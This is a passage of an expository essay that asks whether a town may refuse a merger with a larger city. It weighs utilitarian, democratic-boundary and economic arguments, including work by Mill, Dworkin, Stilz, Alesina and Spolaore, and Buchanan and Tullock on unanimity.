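Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose laws and force referendums. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people in cantons where these rights are stronger reported higher life satisfaction. Better policies could explain this, so they also looked at foreign residents, who live under the same policies but mostly cannot vote. The association was weaker for foreigners, which suggests that citizens benefit from being able to take part as well as from the resulting policies. But cantons also differ in language and culture, so it is hard to be sure of the cause.

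*Distaste for Centralization* (Flèche 2015) provides a better test because it studies changes over time. Between 2000 and 2012, 19 cantons took powers away from their municipalities at different times, so Flèche could compare changes in life satisfaction between places that had centralised and places that had not. Life satisfaction fell after centralisation, and residents felt they had less political influence, although they were no less satisfied with local policies and public services. In the published version, *The welfare consequences of centralization*, the effect is largest among people who expected to benefit most from involvement in political decisions.

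The 2016 merger of French regions is a counterexample. *How do citizens perceive centralization reforms?* finds no fall in life satisfaction after the merger, and a rise in the regions that others had absorbed. Local economies seem to have improved, with unemployment falling faster, and this probably outweighed people's attachment to their old regions.

A utilitarian can accept all of these results. Losing control sometimes harms people a lot and sometimes very little, so a council should find out how much before it decides. This seems sensible, but it makes the town's claim weaker than most defenders of self-determination want. On this account, the residents have no remaining complaint if the city's buses are good enough to make them all happy again.

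Satisfaction surveys can also miss a loss that people have adapted to. Sen and Williams point out that someone living under severe oppression may lack the courage to want freedom, or the experience that would lead her to want it. The people with the least self-rule might then report the smallest loss from lacking it.

Sen and Williams consider a compromise on which something matters only if somebody wants it, but its importance does not depend on how much they want it. Self-rule could then be worth far more than 8 units per resident. But this gives up welfarism, and it oddly implies that self-rule could be very valuable while only one resident slightly wants it, then worthless as soon as she stops.

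### Other people's wishes about the town

If utility measures how strongly people prefer an option, the first reply has another problem. The town residents' wish to govern themselves counts, but so does anyone else's wish to govern them. Suppose each of the 9,000 city residents likes the idea of a united city, and this is worth half a unit to each, even if they never visit the town. That adds 4,500 units for the merger, so it wins again even after counting the town's objection to being overruled in full.

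Dworkin thought we should leave such wishes out. He distinguished personal preferences, about what we get ourselves, from external preferences, about what goods and opportunities other people get. In one of his examples, a community is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that if we count their preferences, we count the swimmers twice, once for their own wish to swim and again for their admirers' wish for them to swim. External preferences can also be hostile. If many people think a minority deserves less, counting their view gives the minority less because others despise it.

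The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this isn't double counting, because the admirers are separate people and each has one preference. He seems right about a count of preferences. The charge is stronger if the aim is to add up welfare, as Ng explains using his own preferences. His preference function is his own welfare plus a fraction, a, of everyone else's:

uₖ = wₖ + a × (the total welfare of everyone else), where a is between 0 and 1.

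If a social total already includes everyone's welfare in full, Ng would not want his partial concern for them added on top.

Adding people's concern for one another to the sum would not change the ranking if everyone gave every other person's welfare the same weight, a. In a group of n people, each unit of welfare would count 1 + a(n − 1) times, whoever had it. But people care more about some people than others. Suppose the city's personal gain and the town's personal loss are both 18,000, and everyone has a = 0.001 for members of their own community and 0 for outsiders. A unit of welfare then counts about ten times if it goes to a city resident and about twice if it goes to a town resident. The gain becomes roughly 180,000 and the loss roughly 36,000, only because the city has more residents.

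Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences from the sum, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that our moral duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. His rule would exclude a city resident's wish to humiliate the town, but not a sincere belief that the region ought to be united. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, reports that Harsanyi later followed Dworkin in excluding all external preferences, including benevolent ones.

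That would deal with the city residents' half a unit each, but it would also exclude part of what the town's residents want. A resident who wants the town to run its own schools wants this for her neighbours and their children as well as for herself. If she has no children, nearly all of her preference may be external. If we count only her personal stake, all that remains of self-rule is her own vote, which almost never changes a result. This is a serious difficulty for the first reply, because people want self-rule for a group.

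### Letting people decide what counts

Sobel notes that many utilitarians want to promote people's well-being, and that many identify well-being with getting what one prefers. But someone might rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than get an important boost to her career, without thinking that saving it would make her own life go better.

If we say that all her preferences are about her well-being, we can't describe her as sacrificing anything for the forest. We also give extra weight to selfish people, since an altruist's preferences partly support others while a selfish person's support only himself. If we say instead that her preference for the forest is not about her well-being, then a total of well-being leaves out something that matters a great deal to her.

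Sobel compares the second option to a waiter who takes an order for salad and asks what the customer would want if health didn't matter. She says ice cream, so the waiter brings it and claims to have respected her preference. Sobel thinks we should let people decide which of their concerns to put forward, as long as they are well informed and understand how we will combine their concerns with everyone else's. He calls this the autonomy principle. Under it, each person controls how to use her share of moral weight, but not the size of that share.

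Under this principle, the childless resident can put her weight behind the town's schools, and we may not tell her that they are none of her business. But a city resident can also put his weight behind annexing the town. Sobel explicitly does not defend a protected sphere in which a person's own choices override everyone else's concerns. So the autonomy principle lets us count the wish for self-rule in full, but it doesn't give the town's wish priority over the city's.

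Sen had already raised another objection, that an idealist's willingness to sacrifice her well-being for a cause does not make it acceptable for the rest of us to ignore her well-being whenever the cause is safe. Sobel finds this powerful, and suggests that people's basic needs should always count, even if they would rather we counted something else. Beyond basic needs, he would let people choose what counts, so if the idealist prefers rainforests to good coffee, we needn't count her coffee.

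This amendment seems reasonable, but it limits the principle where self-rule may conflict most sharply with welfare. A town's residents might want independence so much that they would accept unsafe water to keep it. On the amended view, their need for safe water would count in favour of the merger, even though they oppose it.

### Deferring to each person about their own life

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives a more formal way to separate people's concern for themselves from their concern for others. In his model, a social outcome is a list of individual outcomes, one for each person, and both people and society rank gambles over these lists by expected utility. He then imposes individual sovereignty, the condition that if two gambles differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does.

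Mori also assumes that nobody cares how their own outcome is correlated with other people's. Ann may care about Bob, and about whether Bob does as well as Carol, but not about whether she wins when Bob wins. Her utility is then the sum of a self-regarding part, which depends on her own outcome, and an other-regarding part, which depends on everyone else's.

Together, these assumptions imply that social utility is a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities alone:

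V(x) = a₁s₁(x₁) + a₂s₂(x₂) + … + aₙsₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is what happens to person i, sᵢ is that person's self-regarding utility, and every weight aᵢ is positive. We can see why in three steps.

1. Take two gambles that give Ann the same chances and everyone else the same joint chances, but correlate her outcome with theirs differently. Ann is indifferent between them. Since nothing changes for the others, society must follow Ann and be indifferent too.
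2. Social utility must therefore split into a part that depends on Ann's outcome and a part that depends on everyone else's. The same holds for Bob and each other person, so social utility is a sum with one part for each person.
3. When only Ann's outcome varies, the other-regarding part of her utility stays fixed. Society has to rank these gambles as she does, so its part for Ann must be a positive multiple of her self-regarding utility.

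Gibbard's bedroom example has this structure. In the numerical version, Ann gets 3 units from white walls in her own room and 7 from white walls in Bob's. Bob gets 3 from yellow walls in his own room and 7 from yellow walls in Ann's. With equal weights, the two ways of adding give opposite results.

| Ann's walls | Bob's walls | Sum of all utilities | Sum of self-regarding utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
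| White | White | 10 | 3 |
| Yellow | White | 14 | 0 |
| White | Yellow | 6 | 6 |
| Yellow | Yellow | 10 | 3 |

Mori's rule ranks free choice first and the swap last, even though Ann and Bob both prefer the swap to free choice. Mori avoids Sen's paradox by no longer applying the Pareto principle to preferences about other people.

This is harder to accept when the preferences are generous. Mori proposes that people's concern for others should still help set the weights. For any two people, each member of society has a rate at which they would trade the first person's self-regarding utility for the second's, and society uses the geometric mean of these rates.

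In one of his examples, a person we can call Ann cares equally about herself, Bob and Carol. Bob and Carol each give full weight to themselves and to Ann, but only one eighth to each other. Society's weights are then 1 for Ann and one half each for Bob and Carol, since the cube root of 1 × 1 × ⅛ is ½. Suppose a change would take 11 units from Ann and give Bob and Carol 10 each. By Ann's weights, the change is worth −11 + 10 + 10 = 9. By Bob's and by Carol's, it is worth −11 + 10 + 1.25 = 0.25. All three want the change, including Ann, but by society's weights it is worth −11 + 5 + 5 = −1, so it is rejected. Sovereignty over her own life would not let Ann make this sacrifice for her friends, because it would change their outcomes too.

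Mori acknowledges that the weights can also reflect prejudice. Suppose city residents count a unit for someone in the town as a tenth of a unit for someone in the city, while town residents count the two equally. The geometric mean of these weights across all 10,000 people is about 0.126, so a town loss of 18,000 would count as about 2,300, far less than the city's gain of 18,000. Mori suggests that if existing political systems weigh people in roughly this way, it would help justify courts and constitutions that respond less directly to people's preferences.

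Sovereignty has a more basic limit in the case of the merger, because it applies only when one person's outcome can change without changing anyone else's. In Mori's example, three people live in three houses, one in each. Nobody can move unless somebody else does, so sovereignty places no restriction on society's ranking. Adding a fourth house lets people move one at a time, and sovereignty then applies. If the only options are merger and independence, the boundary changes for all 1,000 town residents at once, so sovereignty does not protect any of them. It would apply if each household could choose its council, but it would then protect households from both councils rather than protect the town.

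Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, keep the Pareto principle, which Mori gives up. They show that any social ranking that satisfies this principle must closely mirror people's ethical views. For example, people's dislike of income inequality among strangers tightly limits how much inequality the social ranking can allow. If people are paternalistic about each other's choices, the social ranking must be paternalistic too. According to Mori, this result leaves very little room for what people want for themselves.

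Suppose a cyclist in the merged city would gain 1 unit from riding without a helmet, and each of the other 9,999 residents would slightly prefer him to wear one, by 0.001 units. Their preferences add up to almost 10 units, so the sum rule requires him to wear it. In a large society, thousands of people may have preferences about how one person lives, and together these can outweigh his own.

Given the results of Mori and of Eden and Piacquadio, a utilitarian has to choose between two options. She can respect unanimous preferences of every kind, in which case what people want for others can outweigh what they want for themselves, or she can defer to people about their own lives and sometimes reject what everyone wants. The second option seems better if she cares about well-being, because the Pareto principle is most convincing when a preference reflects what is good for the person who has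 it. But then she can count the town's wish for self-rule only to the extent that losing self-rule would make the residents' own lives worse.

### Rules that protect self-rule

A utilitarian can also argue that a society which reliably protects self-rule will have more total utility in the long run than one which overrides it whenever that looks beneficial, so she doesn't need to measure the value of self-rule in each case.

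John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument of this kind in *On Liberty* (1859). He appealed to "utility in the largest sense", not to a right independent of utility. People usually know and care more about their own lives than officials do, so when the public interferes in private matters, it will probably interfere badly. People also develop by making their own choices, and everyone can learn from the different ways of life that result. Sidgwick also thought that adults generally guard their own interests better than governments do, though he allowed many exceptions.

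Ng thinks happiness is the only ultimate goal. He would still usually respect preferences that don't serve it, but only for the practical reason that overriding them could encourage illiberal policies that do more harm. If the town's residents mistakenly believed that independence made them happier, their mistake would have no value in itself, but a government that habitually corrected such mistakes would be dangerous.

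Harsanyi adds an argument that works even if officials never make mistakes. He was a rule utilitarian, meaning he would choose the general rule with the best results and follow it, instead of choosing the best act each time. If people could break promises whenever doing so raised the total slightly, nobody could rely on a promise, and people would stop doing useful things that depend on trust. He thought stable rights have similar benefits, and we should not infringe them for an immediate gain except in rare and special cases.

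Suppose a region has 50 towns, and each year a city finds one merger that would raise total utility by 8,000 units. If cities can merge with towns without their consent, every town has to worry that it will be next. If each town then puts off repairs and other projects worth 200 units a year, the region loses 10,000 units a year to gain 8,000, even though each merger is beneficial considered alone.

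This is a strong argument for giving towns legal protection. But, as with the kidney donor's right, it makes one town's protection depend on how the other 49 would react.

R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. He argued that in everyday life we should follow simple principles that we have learned to take seriously, because we are often ignorant, hurried or biased in our own favour. We should calculate only when choosing those principles or when they conflict. One of these principles could be that towns have a right to govern themselves.

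Sen and Williams ask who in society is supposed to hold the utilitarian justification for such principles. If everyone knows the right is only a useful rule, people may start looking for exceptions, but if only a few know, they are managing everyone else's beliefs. Sidgwick accepted that it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend in public. Williams called an arrangement in which an elite keeps the real theory to itself "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors.

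### Two utilitarians on empire

Colonial rule is a hard test for this second reply, because the leading utilitarians disagreed about it. In *Emancipate Your Colonies!*, an address to revolutionary France written in 1793, Bentham argued that the French should give up their colonies. They had just claimed the right to choose their own government, and he asked how they could deny it to others. He also thought that distant rulers would know little about their subjects' needs. Colonies, he argued, cost a country more in defence and wars than it gained from them, since it could trade with them without ruling them. But he later thought that ending British rule in India would do more harm than good.

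Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India, for 35 years. He supported self-government for settler colonies such as Canada, but in *On Liberty* he called despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided the despot aimed to improve them and succeeded. He thought that liberty benefits people only once they can improve through free and equal discussion, and that many peoples had not reached that stage.

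A modern utilitarian can reply that Mill got the facts wrong. He underestimated the societies he described and overestimated what their rulers would do for them. His own arguments for liberty should have made him more cautious, since foreign officials are even less likely than local ones to understand the people they govern. This is a good criticism. Mill's mistake was also easy to make, because he worked for a colonial government and was poorly placed to judge whether its subjects were ready to do without it.

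Idealised preferences would not have helped much. Harsanyi wanted to count people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This makes sense when a patient asks for a medicine without knowing it is poisonous. But a colonial governor could claim his subjects would choose his rule if they understood their situation, and treat their protests as evidence that they did not yet understand it.

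A rule utilitarian's best response is to remove Mill's exception. Rulers who benefit from an empire will tend to judge their subjects unready for self-rule even when they are ready, so a flat ban on governing other peoples without their consent would probably do better than a rule that let rulers decide. This is a powerful argument against nearly every empire that has existed. But it rests on the rulers' bias and ignorance, so it can't explain why the Germans could have objected to permanent American rule after 1945, even if it had been just.

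## Whose utilities are added, and who decides that?

The uncompensated merger raises total utility by 8,000 units only if we count both the city, which gains 18,000, and the town, which loses 10,000. If each council correctly applied the sum rule to its own residents only, they would reach opposite conclusions.

Counting the people in both places may still leave out others whom the merger affects. Suppose the merged city would send more sewage down the river, which would lower the utility of 3,000 people in a village downstream by 3 units each. If we count them too, the merger lowers the total by 1,000. Bentham told legislators to include everyone concerned, so in its pure form the sum rule counts anyone the decision affects, wherever they live.

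Counting everyone's utility makes it hard to keep any decision local. Suppose a town has $100,000 to spend. A playground would give its residents 2,000 units of utility, but spending the same money on malaria treatment in a poorer country would produce 50,000. A council that counts everyone would pay for the treatment. If it faces the same choice every year, the town never gets a playground.

Utilitarians can reply that the total will be larger if each council looks after its own residents, because it knows more about them and they can vote it out. That is a sensible reason to leave playgrounds to town councils, but it doesn't settle the merger, where the two councils look after different people and the question is whose interests should decide.

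The total can also depend on people who don't exist yet. Suppose families in a town would have 200 more children if it stayed independent than if it merged, and each child would have a utility of 50. Total utility would then be 510,000 with independence and 508,000 with the merger, but average utility would be 50 with independence and 50.8 with the merger. The sum and the average rank the options differently because the size of the population depends on which option is chosen.

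### Voting on who may vote

Counting someone's utility is different from giving them a vote. A benevolent monarch could weigh all his subjects' interests equally and still make every decision himself. Democratic theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who should be entitled to take part in which decisions (Bowman 2022, *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*).

A preliminary vote on whether the town should decide alone would only raise the same question of who should vote. A joint electorate would say no and the town's own electorate would say yes, so each would confirm its own right to decide.

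The political theorist Frederick Whelan denied that any principle could determine who belongs to the electorate. He admitted that this casts doubt on democratic decisions in general, since their outcomes depend partly on earlier, "inescapably undemocratic" decisions about membership. People usually don't mind this because they accept the electorate they inherited, but in the case of the merger they don't accept it.

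### Affected or subject

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this "very likely the best general principle of inclusion", but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. Dahl told his readers not to dismiss the idea as absurd.

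Robert Goodin, one of the principle's main defenders, has pointed out a kind of circularity in it. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. If the town votes alone and rejects the merger, the village downstream stays clean and seems to have had no claim to a vote. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which could mean almost everyone in the world.

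In his chapter of Bowman's volume, Goodin argues that defining electorates by territory used to be a reasonable shortcut, because people dealt mostly with their neighbours and an electorate of neighbours included most of the people its decisions affected. We now have frequent and important dealings with people far away, and he thinks the same reasoning supports giving some of them a vote.

Equal votes would be a crude way to apply the principle, since some people have much more at stake than others. Some of its defenders therefore want votes in proportion to stakes. Suppose each city resident gets 2 votes and each town resident gets 10, and all of them vote for their own interests. The merger wins by 18,000 votes to 10,000. When there are only two options, a vote like this is equivalent to the sum rule, and someone has to measure everyone's stakes beforehand.

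The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius reaches a related result about future people. He suggests they are entitled to "guardian angels", who would vote now in their interests. Some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. A democrat who wants to avoid adding up utilities therefore can't rely on those versions of the principle.

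The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those who would have to obey the decision. The villagers get no vote, however dirty the river becomes, because the merged city couldn't tax or arrest them. The town's residents do get a vote, but it may not help them much, because the city's residents would also live under the enlarged council and would still outvote them.

Supporters of this principle disagree about how far it extends. Claudio López-Guerra has used it to argue that citizens who move abroad permanently should lose their vote, since they no longer live under the country's laws. Arash Abizadeh has used a similar idea to argue for including foreigners in decisions about borders. Because guards can turn foreigners back by force, he thinks a state must justify its border laws to them as well as to its citizens. Ashwini Vasanthakumar instead asks who has a stake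 in a political community's flourishing, and concludes that exiles can legitimately keep some influence over the country they had to leave.

Goodin and Arrhenius examine several ways of deciding who is "subject" to a law and reject them all. A law against forging a country's banknotes may apply to forgers anywhere, so if a law subjects everyone it forbids to do something, the whole world is subject to this one. If the state must also be able to enforce the law against a person for them to count as subject to it, a citizen who hides well enough does not count. Tourists have to obey the speed limit, even if they are only staying for a week. A defender can reasonably reply that people count as subject only if they have lived under a whole legal system for some time. That would exclude tourists and forgers abroad, but it would also exclude the foreigners at Abizadeh's border.

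David Miller rejects both principles. He divides the boundary problem into who takes part (constituency), where and to whom the decisions apply (domain), and which matters the body may decide (scope). These distinctions are useful for the merger, because the town might share a water board with the city and keep its own schools. Miller thinks we should choose boundaries by asking what democratic values, especially political equality and solidarity, require.

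These values give the town a better argument than either principle does. If its residents joined the city's electorate and lost every vote about their schools by nine to one, they would have equal votes but no influence, and little reason to trust the majority. The joint electorate would be more acceptable if opinion divided similarly in both places, so that the town's residents were often on the winning side.

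The appeal to solidarity is less attractive when a rich suburb uses it to avoid paying for a poor city's schools. The suburb's residents may feel no solidarity with the city, but perhaps they would if the two places had shared a government for the past fifty years. Political equality can count against the suburb's claim, but only if we already think the two groups should be equals within one political community.

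### A say is not the same as self-rule

People often defend the all-affected principle by arguing that we should control what affects our lives. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* objects that a vote among everyone affected can take this control away. Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice will greatly affect all five, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Giving her more votes than the suitors wouldn't solve the problem, because they shouldn't have a vote at all.

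Stilz thinks groups, too, may make some decisions without giving everyone affected a vote. In 2016 Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants, more than its students and faculty combined, and if those applicants had been able to vote on admissions, they would probably have admitted themselves. When the Navajo Nation chooses a language for its elementary schools, it affects the job prospects of English teachers and the profits of textbook companies, but Stilz thinks the choice still belongs to the Navajo Nation alone. Justice limits a group's right to decide, so Harvard may not reject people because of their race. Within those limits, outsiders have no claim to a vote.

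A defender of the principle can make exceptions for marriages, universities and self-governing peoples. Stilz replies that the exceptions, rather than the principle, then largely determine who may decide. Abizadeh answers that everyone affected should decide the exceptions together. In his view, a democratic state's right to govern itself is "derivative of the self-determination of the 'global demos' as a whole", where the global demos is a people that includes all of humanity.

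But a global electorate could also exceed its authority. Stilz argues that if it voted to merge the Navajo Nation into a larger state against the will of the Nation's members, they would have no reason to consider the result binding. This seems right, so we can't trace every legitimate boundary back to some larger vote. We need an independent account of which groups have a claim to govern themselves, such as Stilz's, which is based on a shared political will.

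A second defence of the all-affected principle is that governments find it harder to ignore people who can vote. Stilz considers factories in Peru whose pollution drifts into Bolivia. In her example, Peru has about 30 million people and Bolivia 10 million. Suppose the factories benefit each Peruvian by 1 unit and harm each Bolivian by 4. If everyone in both countries votes for their own interests, a three-to-one majority allows the pollution, which lowers total utility by 10 million units. Stilz suggests that an international commission might do better if it heard both sides and let them appeal, but gave neither a vote. This is a good reply, and it applies to any small group that shares an electorate with a large one.

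She does not address a third defence, that equal votes matter because they are a way of recognising people as equals. Whether this supports votes across borders depends on whether leaving foreigners out treats them as inferior. Exclusion probably doesn't treat people as inferior when the town decides about its own schools without the city, but it might when a powerful country makes decisions that weaker ones have to accept.

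### How many countries should there be?

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore avoided the question of whom to count by including everyone in the world. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), they compared the borders that would maximise total utility with those that people would vote for. Large countries can spread the cost of government over more taxpayers, but they contain people who want different things from government.

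In their model, people live evenly spread along a line of length 1. A person's position represents both where she lives and what kind of government she prefers. Each country is a segment of the line with one government, which costs k however many people it serves, and all its citizens pay equal taxes. As Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, sets it out, a person's utility is

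u = g(1 − al) + y − t,

where g is the benefit of a government that suits her perfectly, l is her distance from the government, a is the rate at which distance reduces the benefit, y is her income and t is her tax.

We can find the number of countries, N, that maximises total utility as follows.

1. Each government should be in the middle of its country, because moving it would take it away from more people than it brought it closer to.
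2. The countries should be the same size, 1/N. The total loss from distance grows with the square of a country's size, so making one country larger and another smaller adds more to the loss in the first than it saves in the second.
3. Distances in each country range evenly from 0 to 1/(2N), so the average is 1/(4N), and the average loss from distance is ga/(4N).
4. Each country has 1/N of the population and has to raise k, so everyone pays kN in tax.
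5. The average cost is therefore ga/(4N) + kN. One more country reduces the first part by about ga/(4N²) and increases the second by k. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives N = √(ga/4k).

The number of countries that remains stable when people vote on borders is √(ga/2k), about 41% higher than the number the sum rule selects. If ga = 100 and k = 1, the sum rule selects five countries, but voters end up with seven.

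| Number of countries | Average loss from distance | Tax per person | Average total cost | Total cost for people furthest from a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 51 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 3 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 7 | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |

### Why voters choose smaller countries

To see why the two numbers differ, suppose the world has one country, with ga = 60 and k = 10. The average cost is 15 for distance and 10 for tax, or 25 in all. If the country splits in two, the average cost is 7.5 for distance and 20 for tax, or 27.5 in all, so the split lowers total utility.

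But about 58% of people gain from the split and vote for it, although the losers lose more in total than the winners gain. The quarter of the population at each end of the line gets a government that is closer by a quarter of the line's length. This is worth 15 units to each of them, and they pay 10 more in tax, so they gain 5. A woman in the exact middle, whose old government suited her perfectly, now lives on the new border. She loses 15 units from distance and another 10 in tax.

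Goyal and Staal (2004) find a similar pattern in a related model of two regions. People who live near the boundary lose the most from separation, and voting gives their interests too little weight.

Alesina and Spolaore describe the voters' number of countries as inefficiently large, which is true if we judge by the sum of utilities. But the people furthest from a government are the worst off in this model, and the last column of the table shows that they are better off with seven countries than with five. The same formula gives the voters' number and the number that is best for these people. So a follower of maximin would approve of the voters' borders and think that the sum rule makes countries too large. In *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, Spolaore (2022) accepts that economists could use either standard as a benchmark.

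The result also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Radax tried other ways of distributing people along the line and found that the evenly spread population was the exception. In *Globalization and Political Geography*, Etro (2003) let countries choose how much to spend on public services and found that stable countries could then be too large if private goods were poor substitutes for those services.

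Dahm (2002), in *Coalitional Stability and Economic Efficiency*, changed the original rules for redrawing borders, which include a simple majority vote on changes. He considered a map stable if nobody wanted to move to another existing country and no group could make all its members better off by forming a new one. At least one stable map is then efficient, but others may have too many or too few countries. When he kept the original rules but required more than a simple majority to change a border, no map was stable. We therefore can't use the model to work out what democracy does to borders until we have decided who has to agree to a change.

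### Paying regions to stay

The voters in Alesina and Spolaore's model create too many countries only if regions don't pay each other to stay together. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore 2012) explains this with three equally populous regions, North, Centre and South. To add numbers to Spolaore's example, suppose a government costs 30 units per person if a region pays for its own and 10 if all three share one. A united country would adopt the Centre's preferred policies, which for each person in the North and South would be as bad as losing 24 units.

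Uniting saves everyone 20 in tax. Each person in the Centre gains the full 20, but each person in the North and South ends up 4 worse off overall. For every three people, one from each region, the union produces a net gain of 20 − 4 − 4 = 12, yet the voters in the North and South, who make up two thirds of the total, want to break it up. If each person in the Centre paid 16, and each person in the North and South received 8, everyone would gain 4 from the union and vote for it.

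Voters can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose each northerner loses 10 from the Centre's policies and each southerner loses 60. The union then benefits the Centre by 20 and the North by 10, but harms the South by 40. Two thirds of voters want to keep it even though it lowers the total. Here the South could afford to pay the others to let the union end.

Spolaore gives several reasons why governments rarely make payments like these. It is hard to measure how much people dislike living under another region's policies, and a region that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate. The payments may also go from poor regions to rich ones. Eric Weese studied Japanese municipalities and found that the national government could increase welfare by paying richer municipalities to take part in mergers, but it would be hard to persuade everyone else to accept this. Ordinary redistribution from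 rich to poor is easier to arrange, but the poorest regions aren't always the ones that want to leave, and the taxes may give rich regions a new reason to leave.

Another problem is that promises of compensation can be broken. Once the North and South have joined, the Centre can stop paying, and leaving may be much harder than staying out would have been. Italy had a similar problem with its German-speaking province of Bolzano, where separatists turned to violence in the 1960s. In 1971 it signed a treaty with Austria that promised the province more autonomy and sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. The town has no outside state to hold the city to its promises. If the city promised compensation and later cut it, the town's former residents would have only a tenth of the votes to oppose the cut.

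### Borders that outsiders drew

Voters have drawn few of the world's borders. Rulers who keep the taxes they don't spend have a reason to prefer large countries, since one government costs less than three. They can also often ignore how much their subjects' preferences differ from their own. European governments divided up Africa in the nineteenth century without any African representatives. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, said in 1890 that they had "been giving away mountains and rivers and lakes to each other" without knowing exactly where these were.

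According to Spolaore's 2022 review, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou measured some of the consequences by comparing African ethnic groups that the new borders split with groups left whole. The groups' homelands had been similar in geography, economy and culture, but the split groups have suffered longer and more destructive political violence in recent decades. This is fairly strong evidence that the borders themselves did harm.

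When the Bolsheviks drew borders in Central Asia in the 1920s, they paid more attention to the people who lived there. They mostly followed ethnic divisions, while keeping each republic large enough to benefit from economies of scale, much as Alesina and Spolaore's planner would. The exception was north-east Kazakhstan, where many Russian, Ukrainian and German settlers became part of a Kazakh republic. Using secret police reports, Castañeda Dower, Markevich and Zhuravskaya found less ethnic conflict and fewer revolts where the borders had followed ethnic lines than in north-east Kazakhstan. So rulers can apparently reduce the harm from distance without letting anyone vote on the borders.

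## What is lost if everyone affected may refuse?

If the town can refuse the merger, the city can't take 10 units from each town resident to give 2 to each of its own residents. But a right to refuse can block changes that would leave everyone better off, because someone who can refuse a change may hold out for far more than they would lose from it. How much is lost this way depends largely on how many people can refuse separately.

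### Taxes that everyone accepts

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and go ahead only if everyone agreed. Thomas explains in *Knut Wicksell* (2023) that Wicksell wanted taxation to be as fair as a voluntary purchase, in which nobody has to pay more for something "than he believes it to be worth".

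Suppose a footbridge would cost $900 and is worth $600 to Ann, $300 to Bob and $100 to Carol. If they split the cost equally, Carol pays $300 for something worth $100 to her, so she votes against it. If Ann pays $550, Bob $270 and Carol $80, all three gain. Wicksell argued that when a project is worth more than it costs, such a division is always possible in theory. If a parliament could not find one, he took this as proof that the project was not worth the money. In theory, his rule approves the same projects as the Kaldor-Hicks test, but it requires the winners to actually compensate the losers.

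Wicksell expected the state to do more under his unanimity rule, because people oppose many useful projects only for fear of paying too large a share. But he worried that a small minority might use its veto to obstruct everyone else, so he was willing to accept approximate unanimity, such as three quarters or seven eighths of the votes.

### How much agreement to require

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) offer a way to choose the share of people who must agree. They imagine someone picking a voting rule before he knows which decisions the group will face. He expects two kinds of burden. The first is harm from other people's decisions. It is greatest if any one person can act for the group, since each resident could then order repairs to their own street at everyone's expense. It falls as more people have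 to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity because he can block anything that would harm him. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the share required, most steeply near unanimity.

He should choose the rule with the lowest total cost. With some invented numbers, that might look like this:

| Share who must agree | Expected harm from others' decisions | Expected cost of reaching agreement | Total |
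|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 51% | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| 67% | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| 80% | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| 95% | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| 100% | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Here he would choose 80%. A simple majority has no special status in this theory, and the best share varies with the subject. Buchanan and Tullock think people will want near unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, but accept less for ordinary services.

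The argument works best for someone who expects to win some votes and lose others. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock assume that his interests will put him on either side more or less at random. He can then weigh his own future losses against his future gains, and everyone might agree to a rule that doesn't require unanimity. A town resident who expects the city to outvote her nine to one on every important question has no reason to accept that rule.

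The groups that most need a veto may also have the most trouble making decisions with one. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that people in a sharply divided community have good reason to fear each other's decisions, but will also find it hardest to reach agreement. They advise such communities to decide fewer things collectively and to use the smallest political units that can deal with the problem. That advice favours leaving the town alone unless the merger would solve a problem that the two councils can't solve separately.

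### Holding out

Agreement becomes so hard to reach near unanimity because each person controls their own consent, which nobody else can supply. Buchanan and Tullock's example is zoning, where some municipalities let a landowner depart from the rules only if 80% of the neighbours consent.

Suppose a landowner would gain $100,000 from a taller building, and each of ten neighbours would lose $5,000. The landowner could compensate them all for $50,000 and have $50,000 left. But if all ten have to agree, any one of them can demand $55,000, their own loss plus the whole surplus. If two of them did this, the landowner would have to pay $150,000 in total, so the building wouldn't go up and everyone would lose a chance to gain.

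If only eight neighbours have to agree, one who asks for too much risks getting nothing, because the landowner can turn to someone else. This makes a deal much more likely. But the landowner can then leave two neighbours without compensation, each losing $5,000, so relaxing the rule gives up some of the protection that made a veto attractive.

### What a veto protects

A unanimity rule protects whatever happens when people fail to agree. Rae objects in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that it would let him refuse to give up his twenty-seventh fur coat even if someone else's sick child needed food. He also cites the point that a government that does nothing is still making a choice.

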